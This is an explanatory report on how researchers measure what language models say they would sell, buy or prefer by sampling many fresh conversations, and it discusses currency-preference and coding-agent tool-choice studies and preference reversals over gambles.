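# What language models say they would sell, and to whom: measuring stated economic preferences by repeated independent sampling

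## What is being measured, and how is it done?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, which a chat product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini displays as a reply. People use these products for advice, including advice on how to earn money. The program picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different replies, and asking once reveals little about what a model would sell, and to whom. The method is to ask a question many times, each time in a new conversation, and count how often each answer appears. The results are percentages, such as the share of replies that name a digital product or the share that name small businesses as the buyer. Researchers have used this method on economic questions about fair prices, the division of money and public budgets. Few have asked models the open question of what they would sell,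 so much of the evidence comes from related questions.

### One reply is one draw

A model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, the logit, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever sends the request can often choose, then the probability of token i is

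p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A higher temperature spreads the probability over more tokens, while a lower one concentrates it on the most likely token. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

The probabilities can be far more uneven than the question suggests. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal chances, and read off the probabilities for the first token of its answer. One digit had a probability of 66% and another 31%, leaving about 3% for the other eight. When they repeated the test on the base version, the model as it was before post-training (the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), every digit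 had a probability between 5% and 14%.

A whole reply is a chain of such picks. For the purpose of counting, though, exact sentences matter little. "Spreadsheet templates for small shops" and "budget templates, sold to local businesses" are different strings and the same answer. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, give a definition that handles this. Write P(y) for the probability that the model produces the reply y, and φ(y) for the answer that a reader or a program extracts from y. The probability of the answer x is then

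π(x) = Σ P(y), summed over all replies y for which φ(y) = x.

Replies that contain no valid answer go into a category of their own, so the total still comes to one.

In an open question, the model answers in its own words, with no list of options. There are too many possible replies to compute this sum exactly, so researchers estimate it. They draw n replies, called samples, label each one, and take the fraction labeled x, called the share. The same arithmetic works for a forced choice, in which the model must pick one of the options in the prompt, but the extraction step is much easier.

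Repeated sampling sometimes produces the same answer every time. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 a survey question from the 1980s about a hardware store that raises the price of its $15 snow shovels after a snowstorm. They tested four new prices and six political outlooks, which the prompt assigned to the model, and collected 100 replies at temperature 1 for each of the 24 combinations. In about half of the combinations, all 100 replies agreed. This is evidence that the distribution of replies is very concentrated, but it does not establish that the model holds a view strongly.

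Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people report they would choose, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices show in concrete situations. They have long known that the two can differ. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applied this distinction to language models. In its terms, counts of a model's answers to "what would you sell?" record stated preferences, whether or not the answers predict anything the model does.

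### From the prompt to the count

The work starts with a written record of everything that could change the answer. The first item is the prompt, the full text that the model receives before it answers. This includes any system prompt, which gives standing instructions from a developer or operator and precedes the user's question. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a study of simulated coin flips, treats the phrasing of a prompt as part of what defines the distribution, just like the probability that the prompt asks for. In that sense, changing the phrasing starts a new experiment.

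Settling the prompt early also helps keep the research honest. Because requests are cheap, a researcher can try prompts until one gives the hoped-for result, then publish that one. Horton and colleagues compare this "prompt hacking" to the selective reporting of statistical tests. They propose that researchers show their results under many variations of the prompt and make all their code public.

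The measurement must also specify the exact version of the model, since the company behind a product replaces the underlying model from time to time. It must specify the temperature too, which researchers often set to 1 to leave the probabilities as the model computed them. Raising the temperature can have little effect when the model strongly favors one answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to produce one of two answers with target probabilities such as 70% and 30%. On some targets, the logit of the leading answer exceeded that of the runner-up by 14. By the formula above, the odds in favor of the leading answer are then exp(14/T) to one at temperature T. That is about 1.2 million to one at temperature 1 and still about 1,100 to one at temperature 2, the highest the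 service accepts. A 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17.

The model may also not run at the temperature the researcher requests. Parikh (2026) warns in *The One-Word Census* that not all companies that host models apply the requested temperature, and he reports how varied each model's answers are as a rough check on the temperature actually used.

The record should also include whether the model could reason before answering and whether it had access to tools. Many current models can write out a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and the researcher can often switch this on or off. When Gu and colleagues at Google DeepMind switched it off and asked Qwen3 for a random number from 1 to 100, every answer was 42. Tools include web search and programs that run code. When the same team let Google's Gemini models write and run code to draw their random numbers, the answers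 became identical across requests, probably because the environment that ran the code restarted from the same internal seed each time. For a question about what to sell, web search is more likely to complicate the results, because the replies would depend on which pages the search returned that day.

With the settings fixed, the researcher sends each request in a fresh context. The context is everything the model can read when it writes an answer, including earlier turns of the conversation. A fresh context is a new conversation that contains only the prompt, so the model can't see its earlier answers. Parikh's census is a clean example. He gave 105 models 96 short prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." He asked each model for eight answers to each prompt, used no system prompt, and opened a new conversation every time.

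The raw replies are then stored, with dates, before anyone interprets them. This takes almost no effort and makes it possible to redo every later step. Labelling comes next, and it takes some care even for one-word answers: Parikh's program reduces "A common color is blue." to "blue", merges plurals with singulars, and sets aside replies that run past 15 words or merely acknowledge the request. Of his 78,708 requests, 78,348 gave a usable answer. An open question about selling leaves the labeller (the person or model that assigns the labels) much more to decide, and different decisions can give different shares. The last step is to count the labels.

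From here on, this report uses an invented example with invented numbers. A researcher sends the prompt "Name one thing you would sell and who would buy it" 100 times, each time in a fresh context, and labels the product and the buyer in each reply.

| Part of the answer | Label | Samples out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Digital product (34 templates, 28 e-books or courses) | 62 |
| Product | Freelance service | 21 |
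| Product | Software tool | 9 |
| Product | Other | 3 |
| Product | Non-answer | 5 |
| Buyer | Small businesses | 54 |
| Buyer | Freelancers | 26 |
| Buyer | AI agents or their operators | 8 |
| Buyer | Other | 7 |
| Buyer | None | 5 |

A non-answer is a refusal, a question back, or a reply that doesn't give exactly one choice. Shares are percentages of all 100 samples, including non-answers, so the share for digital products is 62%. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone, which might include purchases.

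The two counts do not determine how many replies pair a digital product with a small-business customer. With 62 replies in one group and 54 in the other, the overlap could be anywhere from 16 to 54. Measuring what would be sold to whom requires keeping each reply's two labels together and counting the pairs.

### What a fresh context secures

If no request contains an earlier reply, one reply cannot influence another. As long as the model and the settings stay the same, every reply also comes from the same distribution. Statisticians call such draws independent and identically distributed, and the usual margins of error for a percentage depend on both properties. *Flipping Against All Odds* counts 100 separate replies to one prompt as 100 draws on this basis.

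Without a fresh context for each sample, the measurement becomes unreliable. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) looked at questions that came up more than once across 100 conversations with LLaMA-3.1-Instruct, a model from Meta. Some of them got opposite kinds of answer in different conversations. This happened more often in conversations that had kept to a single topic, where one might have expected steadier answers.

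This guarantee is narrow because all 100 samples in the invented example share one wording, one model version and one date. If the phrase "one thing you would sell" steers the model towards small downloadable goods, it does so in every sample, and drawing 10,000 samples would only measure that effect more precisely. Running 100 samples in one configuration is closer to interviewing one person 100 times, who forgets each interview, than to polling 100 people. Horton and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for economists, who can seem to get only a single observation from an experiment on a language model because it is a single model. They respond by deliberately varying the assigned characters, the temperature and the model.

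Independence can also fail without anyone noticing. Some chat products keep notes about a user between conversations, so a new conversation may start with old material in its context. A researcher who has spent the week asking about online templates could get more templates back. Personalisation can have a similar effect by adding stored instructions or details such as the user's occupation. Sending the requests from a program through the company's API, which bypasses the chat product, mostly avoids both problems. Gu, Wang and Han used the APIs for this sort of question. They advise anyone who works in the web interface to make a "cold start" for every prompt, because a model tends to stay consistent with an earlier answer in its context.

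Cached replies are a cruder hazard. Software that sits between the researcher and the model may store a reply and return it whenever an identical request arrives. A hundred requests then produce one draw and 99 copies, and the share comes out at a perfect 100%. Long replies that match word for word at temperature 1 are a warning sign. (Providers also cache their processing of a repeated prompt. That saves money and leaves the random draw alone.)

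The hardest leak to detect is a change in the model itself. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes that can occur while a model's address stays the same: further training, compression to make the model cheaper to run, replacement by a smaller model that imitates it, or a new system prompt. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), earlier research has repeatedly found such changes made without notice to users. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a monitoring program queried 189 access points at 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Based on shifts in the output, it flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 of the access points. Of these changes, 34 concerned open-weight models, which one might expect to stay the same because anyone can download their files. Two of the providers declined to share details when asked.

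The risk of such a change is small in a run that finishes within an hour, but large in a comparison between March and September. In a longer run, mixing the order of the questions helps because a change halfway through then affects all of them alike. Comparing the early replies with the late ones also helps.

### Why not ask ten times in one conversation, or ask for a list?

Repeating the question within one conversation is easier, but the model can then see its previous answers, which changes what is being measured. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on eight models, all of them now old. It asked each question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a row within one conversation, shuffling the order of the options each time. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o answered 7 in about 70% of the separate conversations, but gave each digit about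 10% of the time within one conversation.

The shift was smaller on questions of preference, where the most frequent answer fell from 89% on average to 68%. Vo and colleagues interpret the remaining tendency as a sign of genuine preference, which may be too generous. The experiment does establish that earlier answers change later ones. Gu and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced the pattern in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to move away from recent values when the prompt listed all the previous draws. The sequence swung back and forth when the prompt showed only the last draw.

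A seller's list from one long conversation would probably look more varied than the replies 100 separate users receive. Anyone who wants to know what a new user is told when asking once needs the number from fresh contexts.

A more basic problem with asking for a list of ten is that, if the items must differ, each appears only once, so a product that would win 60% of single draws looks no more popular than one that would win 1%. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a version that allows repeats, in which the model writes 30 draws in one reply as a string of option numbers. But earlier draws can influence later ones. When the DeepMind team requested 1,024 random digits at once, the models often returned the wrong number of digits, and in some runs the digits repeated in a cycle of ten. The totals could look fairly even when the order was far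 from random.

A third shortcut is to ask the model for the probabilities directly, so that one request replaces a hundred. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) prints a prompt that asks for a number of responses and an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how probable each one is. For some purposes this works better than sampling. Jang and colleagues tested ways of getting GPT-4o to reproduce the results of American opinion surveys, and scored each method by its total variation distance from the real results, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. Replies from 100 simulated respondents per question scored 0.46, and a single request for the whole distribution scored 0.22. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same tendency in most general-purpose models on nine tasks from behavioural science, though models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do better when sampled.

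Each of these comparisons uses a distribution outside the model as its standard, such as how people answered a survey, and shows that a model can describe such a distribution without being able to produce answers that follow it. For example, Arabi and colleagues told a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time and asked for one toss. The model gave heads a probability of 68%. Yet on five common families of distribution, it could name the right family and parameters for at least 90% of the targets.

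Newer and larger models also show the gap. Gu and colleagues at Google DeepMind told three recent Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, choosing each with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate requests, each model inspected at least one server in no more than 3.4% of cases. The team notes that strong models can work out that equal probabilities are the best policy.

When the question is what a model will answer, samples of its answers are the standard for judging its own description of them. Research on self-knowledge in models assumes this. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) asks a model how likely it is to answer a given question correctly and checks the estimate against independently sampled answers. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) has a model predict the probabilities it will give after reasoning through a moral dilemma, and then has it do the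 reasoning. In the invented example, a model that said "templates, 40%" would be forecasting its own replies, and one would test that forecast against the 34 templates among the 100 samples.

Another option is to read the token probabilities directly, as in the digit experiment with Qwen3-8B. For a forced choice with one-letter answers, this can be exact and needs no repetition. It works poorly for open questions, because the choice is spread over many tokens and phrasings. It also works poorly for models that reason before answering, because the reasoning may already have settled the answer, so the answer token's probability applies only to that one chain of reasoning. Many services also do not disclose token probabilities.

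### A leaner protocol

Questions of everyday advice use a cheaper version of the procedure. It uses the API with a very short system prompt that tells the model to give advice and keep it brief. Each question has several wordings with roughly the same meaning, and the requests rotate through them. A second model reads every reply and reduces it to a short standard answer such as "yes" or "dog", following instructions written for that question. A program counts the answers. If the first answers match, the run stops, which saves money but can make an answer that is only the most common look unanimous. If they differ, more requests follow until one answer stands out.

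Rotating the wordings makes the result less dependent on any one phrasing, but it also means that the tally estimates an average over wordings. Suppose half of the requests use a wording under which 90% of replies name a digital product, and half use one under which 30% do. The pooled share is 60%, which describes neither wording. The averaging does no harm as long as the record shows which wording produced each reply.

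The short system prompt also makes the answers less typical of ordinary use. Without it, models often decline to choose ("that is a personal decision") or hedge ("the first option if you have savings, the second if you don't"). Both count as non-answers, and the prompt's instructions to be brief and direct make them rarer. Most users give no such instructions, and in ordinary use a model might first ask what skills the seller has. Chat products also add standing instructions, safeguards and tools such as web search, all of which can change the reply, so a share measured through the bare API is at best a rough guide to what users of the product see. The second model will also sometimes misclassify a hedged reply as a firm answer.

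The protocol works best on questions that can be answered without further facts. Whether to quit a job is a poor question for it, because any sensible reply depends on the job. The selling question falls between these cases. It requires no facts about the person asking, but what anyone would sell depends on what they own and can do, which the prompt doesn't specify. The model may therefore rely on an assumption that never appears in its reply. Horton and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their experiment, in which a model chose between applicants for a dishwashing job, with and without a minimum wage. The minimum wage had a larger effect on whom the model hired when the prompt stated that the usual wage was $12 an hour. They suggest that, without this information, the model had assumed a usual wage that shifted with the wages the applicants requested.

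## What do models answer when the economic question is open?

Asking where to put $10,000 leaves out as much as the selling question does. A human adviser would first ask about the person's debts, age and plans. In 2026 Cody Collier asked 65 models from 30 companies this and other everyday questions, and *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) summarises the results. Of the answers that named something, 98% named an index fund, which buys all the shares in a market index such as the S&P 500. When asked what to study, the models answered computer science 90% of the time.

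Collier recorded 127,918 answers, or about 1,970 per model across all questions. He used the models' APIs, with no system prompt and no memory of earlier conversations. The experiment is one person's work and has not been peer reviewed. An independent recount of his published data gave slightly different figures but the same pattern.

Shares this high leave little room for models to disagree. If all the models supplied about equally many answers, the remaining 2% on the $10,000 question equals the output of 1.3 models, so at most one model can have recommended something other than an index fund every time. Many personal finance books recommend an index fund to the general reader. The 90% share for computer science is more surprising, because there is no such standard advice on which subject to study, or on what to sell.

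When Collier told models to avoid the obvious answer, they all moved to the same second answer. Parikh found the same pattern without that instruction in his one-word census, where most models named ketchup as a condiment and 91% of the other answers were mustard. Users who ask for something less obvious to sell may therefore avoid the most common product but all get the same alternative.

The answers did shift when the prompt included specific details about the person's situation or a random number for the model to choose with. These probably work differently. Details change the question, so a nurse with free evenings and a carpenter with a van are no longer asking the same thing. A random number supplies the randomness that models are bad at producing themselves, without changing the question. However, it can only select among the candidates the model comes up with.

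Neely concludes that companies will get the same recommendations as their competitors if they ask the same few models. The problem is more direct for a person who wants something to sell, because advice to sell budget templates is worth less to each person who gets it if thousands of others get it too.

Detail may also help less than one would hope. Klement's *The downside of AI for investment analysis* describes an experiment in which Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, and his colleagues had seven models value a stock in 64 scenarios. The scenarios differed in the analysts' consensus, the recent price trend, the valuation and the volatility. The more capable a model was, the less its valuations varied across the scenarios. Facts about a stock differ from facts about a person, so this result is only a reason to check whether personal detail has the intended effect.

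Models can also stop favoring the index fund when the request changes. *AI選股致命傷！美NBER研究示警*, by 余, reports on a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research in which four chatbots built stock portfolios. Nearly all of them bought Nvidia. Semiconductor companies made up 41% of the portfolios on average, about twice their weight in the S&P 500, and Gemini 2.5 Flash held a median of only 4.5 stocks. The portfolios were also volatile: if the index had fallen 10%, they would have fallen about 16%. The chatbots could browse the web, and the best predictor of a recommendation was how much press coverage a company had received. The paper is preliminary, and its results for three of the four models rest on about four weeks of trading. Still, the 98% is hard to read as a settled preference for diversification, because chatbots asked for a portfolio built fairly concentrated ones.

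### Which money would an agent use?

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?* asked 36 models what money they would use if they earned and spent it themselves. The models chose Bitcoin in 48.3% of 9,072 replies, stablecoins in 33.2%, and ordinary currency or bank money in 8.9%. Stablecoins are digital tokens that aim to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Methodology* describes 28 scenarios, seven for each of four uses of money: saving, paying, setting prices and making final settlement. The scenarios don't list options to choose from. One gives the agent 100,000 units of value to store for five years and asks for its single preferred instrument. Each model answered each scenario nine times, once for each combination of three temperatures (0, 0.3 and 0.7) and three random seeds, the numbers that start the sequence of random picks.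 This produced 252 replies per model. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then sorted all the replies into seven categories.

The 252 replies are 28 small experiments of nine samples each. Those nine carry less information than nine independent draws, because at temperature 0 a new seed should change little. The institute reports that Bitcoin's share stayed between 48.1% and 48.7% across the temperatures, and concludes that the preference is in the models' weights. That may be right, but a pooled share can stay flat while individual models shift in opposite directions, and the temperature setting had no effect on several of the reasoning models.

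The four uses of money got quite different answers:

| Use of money | Bitcoin | Stablecoins | Ordinary currency and bank money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | 79.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Setting prices | 47.0% | 29.5% | 15.7% |
| Paying | 36.0% | 53.2% | 5.1% |
| Final settlement | 30.9% | 43.4% | 8.8% |

The savings figure is the most striking, and the wording of the scenarios probably raised it. One of the seven scenarios includes a request for savings "not tied to any single country's monetary policy or banking system", which comes close to excluding national currencies. Two others include a request that the agent avoid depending on any single institution. Even if every reply to these three scenarios was Bitcoin, they would account for only 972 of the 1,794 Bitcoin replies about saving. Bitcoin would still have taken 822 of the 1,296 replies to the other four scenarios, or 63%, so the three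 can't have produced the majority on their own.

The system prompt is harder to set aside, since it came before every scenario. It describes the model as an autonomous agent with no loyalty to any currency or financial institution, and lists the properties on which it should base its decisions, including censorship resistance, programmability and counterparty risk (the danger that whoever holds or owes the money fails to pay). Advocates of Bitcoin make their case in much the same terms. The list also includes volatility, which counts against Bitcoin, so not every property favors it. The institute acknowledges that the framing may have influenced the results and leaves other framings to future work, so the size of any effect is still unknown.

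The system prompt may also explain why models proposed units of energy or computing time as money in 86 replies, all of them about setting prices. The prompt tells the agent that it manages its own computational resources, although the institute stresses that no prompt suggested the idea.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute calls itself a nonpartisan research organization in its press release, *Study* (2026), but it published the work itself and has a stake in the answer. Its founder David Zell, one of the four authors, used to direct policy at the Bitcoin company BTC Inc, and another author led a US senator's work on Bitcoin and AI policy. In a statement quoted in HODL FM's *ai models prefer bitcoin*, Zell says the reason for the study was that talk about agents' monetary preferences had been "entirely speculative". The institute concludes from the results that agents will demand Bitcoin infrastructure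 and that policymakers should prepare for it. But its own list of limitations states that models' preferences do not predict real-world adoption. That limitation seems right to me, because the study recorded what models said in imagined situations, and it undercuts the conclusion.

### Agreement and consistency

The 48.3% is an average over models as well as over uses of money, and some models are far from it. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Models* reports Bitcoin shares ranging from 17.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to 91.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

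Two quantities are easy to confuse here. Consistency is how often one model repeats its own answer, while agreement is how often different models give the same one. For a single question, let p_m(x) be the probability that model m gives the answer x in a fresh context. The consistency of model m is then the chance that two of its samples match,

C_m = Σ_x p_m(x)²,

and the agreement between models m and k is the chance that one sample from each will match,

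A_mk = Σ_x p_m(x) · p_k(x).

The pooled share of x is the average of p_m(x) over the models, so it doesn't show whether answers vary between models or within each model. Suppose one model always answers "templates" to the selling question and another always answers "tutoring". Each has a consistency of 1, their agreement is 0, and the pool is half templates and half tutoring. If instead both models pick between the two answers with equal chances, consistency and agreement are both 0.5, but the pooled shares are the same. A user of one model would get the same answer every time in the first case, but could get either answer in the second.

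Pooled shares also depend on which models are in the pool. Anthropic made 12 of the 36 models the institute tested, and those 12 chose Bitcoin in 68.0% of replies on average, compared with 25.9% for OpenAI's five. Without Anthropic's models, Bitcoin's share drops to about 38%, and stablecoins lead instead with a little over 40%.

The breakdown also weakens the institute's claim that smarter models prefer Bitcoin more. The claim rests on four Anthropic models, whose Bitcoin shares rise from 41.3% (Claude 3 Haiku) through 82.1% and 89.7% to 91.3% (Claude Opus 4.5). Those four exclude Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model, at 52.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 76.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which has the highest intelligence score in the study, mostly chose stablecoins, and the institute notes that this contradicts the claim.

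Parikh's census measures agreement and consistency separately. To measure agreement, he calculates the share s of all the other models' answers that match each of a model's answers. The answer's surprisal is −log₂(s), with a small correction to keep it finite when no other model gave that answer. The model's score is its average surprisal, and one extra bit means that its answers are half as likely among the other models. To measure consistency, he divides the number of different answers a model gives to a prompt by the number of samples.

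Claude Fable 5 shows why both are necessary. It named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit eight times out of eight, while most other models gave more common answers. Its surprisal was 1.76 bits, against 1.19 for Claude Sonnet 5, so its answers were consistent but differed from those of other models. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had by far the highest surprisal, at 5.30 bits, but much of that came from variation among its own answers. Its surprisal fell by about 2 bits when Parikh made it give its most likely answer every time.

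### What a coding agent buys, and what it builds itself

Some models already make modest purchasing decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes software inside a user's project, and when the project needs payments or a database, it has to pick somebody's product or write its own. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave it 100 prompts in 20 categories, such as "i need a database, what should i use". No prompt named a product. For each of four small starter projects, they ran the prompts that suited it three times on each of three Claude models, restoring the project after every prompt. This produced 2,430 responses, of which 2,073 contained a main choice they could identify. In many of the others, the agent had asked a question or requested permission to go ahead.

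In some categories, the agent nearly always chose the same product. GitHub Actions, which tests and releases software automatically, accounted for 152 of 162 choices in its category, and Stripe for 64 of 70 in payments. But the agent's most common choice overall was to write the feature itself, which it did in 252 cases, or 12%. It wrote its own feature flags, which are switches that turn part of a program on or off, 69% of the time.

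That share has since grown. Amplifying, the firm through which Ong and Vikati publish, repeated the prompts with two newer models in *What Fable Actually Chooses*. Custom code made up 21.4% of choices for Claude Fable 5 and 20.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. In the invented example from earlier, 8 of the 100 replies named AI agents or their operators as the buyer. A seller who followed that advice and offered them a small piece of software might find that they would rather write it themselves.

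The agent's reasons were sometimes mundane. In one project it wrote its own login system and explained that Supabase, a hosted database and login service, needs an account and access keys that only the user can create. In about a third of its custom builds (53 of 163), Fable named a product that could replace the build later. The agent had postponed some of these products until the project grew, but a simple count of its choices would treat them all as rejected.

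In the original study, all three runs of the same model, prompt and project gave the same tool 73% of the time. They matched for 93% of prompts about package managers, which install the code libraries a project uses, but for only 40% of prompts about live updates between users. If every prompt instead had a favorite tool with a 90% share, the overall rate would also be about 73%, since 0.9³ is about 0.73.

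The three models also agreed closely, with the same top tool in 18 of 20 categories once Ong and Vikati separated the programming languages. All three come from one company, so this is weaker evidence than agreement across Collier's 30 models. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, also from Anthropic, made the same decision between building and using a product 95% of the time, but picked the same tool only 80% of the time. The decision to use a product seems more consistent across these models than the choice of which one.

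Pooling results across models can hide a reversal in preference, even among one company's models. For the library that connects a Next.js web project to its database, Sonnet 4.5 chose Drizzle 21% of the time, Opus 4.5 chose it 60% of the time, and Opus 4.6 chose it every time. The pooled share is 61%, which is close to Opus 4.5's share but far from the other two. Prisma, an older rival, fell from 79% to 0% over the same three models. Pooling across projects also hides differences. The models chose the hosting service Vercel 77% of the time overall, but they chose it every time in the JavaScript projects and chose Railway 82% of the time in the Python project.

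Amplifying has a commercial interest in these results. According to its own site (Amplifying, 2026), it helps makers of developer tools measure and improve how coding agents find and use their products, so it gains if they believe that an agent's choice matters. Unlike the Bitcoin Policy Institute's interest, this one doesn't favor a particular winner. The original study also published its prompts, raw responses and analysis code. Ong and Vikati acknowledge its main weakness, which is that one can't tell from the counts whether a tool comes first because it is good or because it is common in the training text.

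### Why the answers bunch

Models' answers also bunch together on questions outside economics. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, tested for this with about 26,000 open-ended questions and, according to KQED's news report *The AI 'Hivemind'*, more than 70 models. By Parikh's account, the paper found that models repeat themselves and, more strongly, that different models resemble each other. The blogger finisky gives an example in *The Hivemind of Language Models*, writing that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini all recommend *Moon* when asked for an underrated science fiction film.

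The size of that effect is disputed because of how Jiang and colleagues measured resemblance. Their method converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and counts two answers as alike when their embeddings are close enough. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose critique Parikh summarises, found that 20% to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers also count as alike by this measure, though part of the effect remained under their stricter test.

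Parikh avoids the problem by comparing single words exactly, and the answers still cluster. In 28 of his 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of all replies from 105 models. Toyota, for instance, made up 94% of replies in its category. The 87 models from major laboratories clustered slightly more than the full set, so small or unusual models weren't responsible. The models' answers were also more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which he had records of human answers.

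Parikh found that the models' favorite answer was the most frequent word among the candidates in only 14 of the 96 categories. This was a simple test, using data on how often words occur, of whether models repeat whatever is most common in their training text. "Potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", yet it made up 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If models had picked words in proportion to their frequency, the favorites would have averaged 12% of answers, but they averaged 63%.

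This rules out the simple version, though I think training text could still play a larger role than the numbers suggest. The relevant measure is how often "templates" appears as an answer to questions about what to sell, and the word's overall frequency is a poor guide to that. The web has many articles on ways to earn extra money, and they may well repeat a short list of ideas.

Post-training can then turn a lead into a near-monopoly. In preference training, people or other models compare replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce replies with a high reward. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from where it started. Let q(y) be the probability of the reply y before this training, r(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. With the usual penalty, the best possible result gives two replies a and b the odds

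p(a) / p(b) = [q(a) / q(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

The starting odds come from the earlier training. The exponential comes from the reward, so even a small preference among the judges can shift the answers a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "templates" and "dog walking" start out equally likely, that templates get 0.3 more reward, and that β is 0.1. The odds become e³, or about 20 to 1, and templates go from half of the model's answers to about 95%.

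Jiang and colleagues found that reward models and language models acting as judges both prefer usual answers. If reward models at different companies share this preference, it would push all their products towards the same answer, which would help explain the agreement between models as well as the consistency of each one.

Parikh examined three training pipelines that have released their intermediate versions and found that the largest step towards the common answers came during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Later stages, including preference training, changed little. A study by Liu, which Parikh cites, instead traces the narrowing of answers to preference training. The two findings may be compatible, because Liu looked at variety within a single model and Parikh at how close a model's answers come to other models' answers. If so, imitating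 similar examples brings the models together, and preference training then makes each of them more repetitive.

The common answer can still change, as the move from Prisma to Drizzle shows. Ong and Vikati suspect that newer training text causes such shifts, and they describe how a shift could reinforce itself. When a tool appears more often in recent text, models recommend it more, more developers adopt it, and their code and articles become training text for the next model. Ideas about what to sell could spread the same way if enough people ask a model, follow its advice and write about the results.

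## What do models answer when they must choose an option or name a price?

The question "Would you rather sell budget templates or an hour of tutoring?" is a forced choice, and repeated samples give a choice share, such as 70% for templates. Each answer to "What is the lowest price you would accept for this template?" is a number, so repeated samples form a distribution of selling prices.

Researchers can also infer prices from a model's choices, without asking it to name a price. They have the model choose between two products that differ in quality and price, repeat this for hundreds of pairs, and estimate from the choices how much more it would pay for higher quality. Economists call this amount willingness to pay.

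If a model had one fixed ranking of the things it could sell, all these methods would recover it, and the model would ask more for whichever thing it preferred to own. People often rank things differently when choosing than when pricing, and models do too.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published an experiment using pairs of gambles. One gamble in each pair gave a high chance of a small prize, and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer gamble when picking between the two, but put a higher price on the riskier one when pricing each separately. In 1973 they reported the same result from Las Vegas, and the pattern became known as preference reversal.

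A mismatch between choices and prices matters because someone who acted on both could lose money repeatedly. Suppose she would buy or sell a riskier gamble at $12 and a safer one at $9, but would choose the safer one over the riskier one. A trader who owns both sells her the riskier gamble for $12, gives her the safer one in exchange for it, and then buys the safer one back for $9. He owns both gambles again and has gained $3.

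A 2026 experiment looked for the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles built like the ones from the 1970s, plus eight check pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. For each pair, the models answered three questions, each in a fresh context: which gamble they preferred, what price they would sell the safer one for, and what price they would sell the riskier one for. The prompts came in three formats, with the probabilities as decimals, as fractions in a bulleted list, or as decimals in a story about owning the gambles. Each model answered every question ten times in each format at both its lowest and its highest reasoning setting, for a total of 25,920 requests (36 pairs × 3 questions × 3 formats × 2 settings × 4 models × 10 samples).

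An invented pair shows how to compare the choices with the prices. The safer gamble pays $10 with a probability of 90% and the riskier one pays $30 with a probability of 30%, so each is worth $9 on average. Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble in 8 of 10 samples. It always asks $9 for the safer gamble, but for the riskier one it asks $12 seven times, $9 twice and $6 once. Let s be the share of choices that go to the safer gamble, here 0.8. Let q be the chance that a random price for the safer gamble is higher than a random price for the riskier one, with a tie counted as half. Here q is 0.1 + 0.2/2 = 0.2. A randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices then disagree with probability

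s(1 − q) + (1 − s)q = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The first term, 0.64, represents the classic reversal, in which the model chooses the safer gamble but asks a higher price for the riskier one. The second term, 0.04, represents the opposite case, in which the model chooses the riskier gamble but asks a higher price for the safer one.

With probabilities written as decimals, the four models' average rate of disagreement was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning setting and 30.7% at the highest. At the lowest setting, the classic reversal accounted for 38.9 of the 48.4 percentage points and its opposite for only 9.5. Random answers would also produce a rate near 50%, since the formula gives 0.5 when s and q are both 0.5, but they would split evenly between the two directions. The difference between the two directions is s − q, so the models chose the safer gamble about 29 percentage points more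 often than they priced it higher. At the highest setting the gap was still 20 points.

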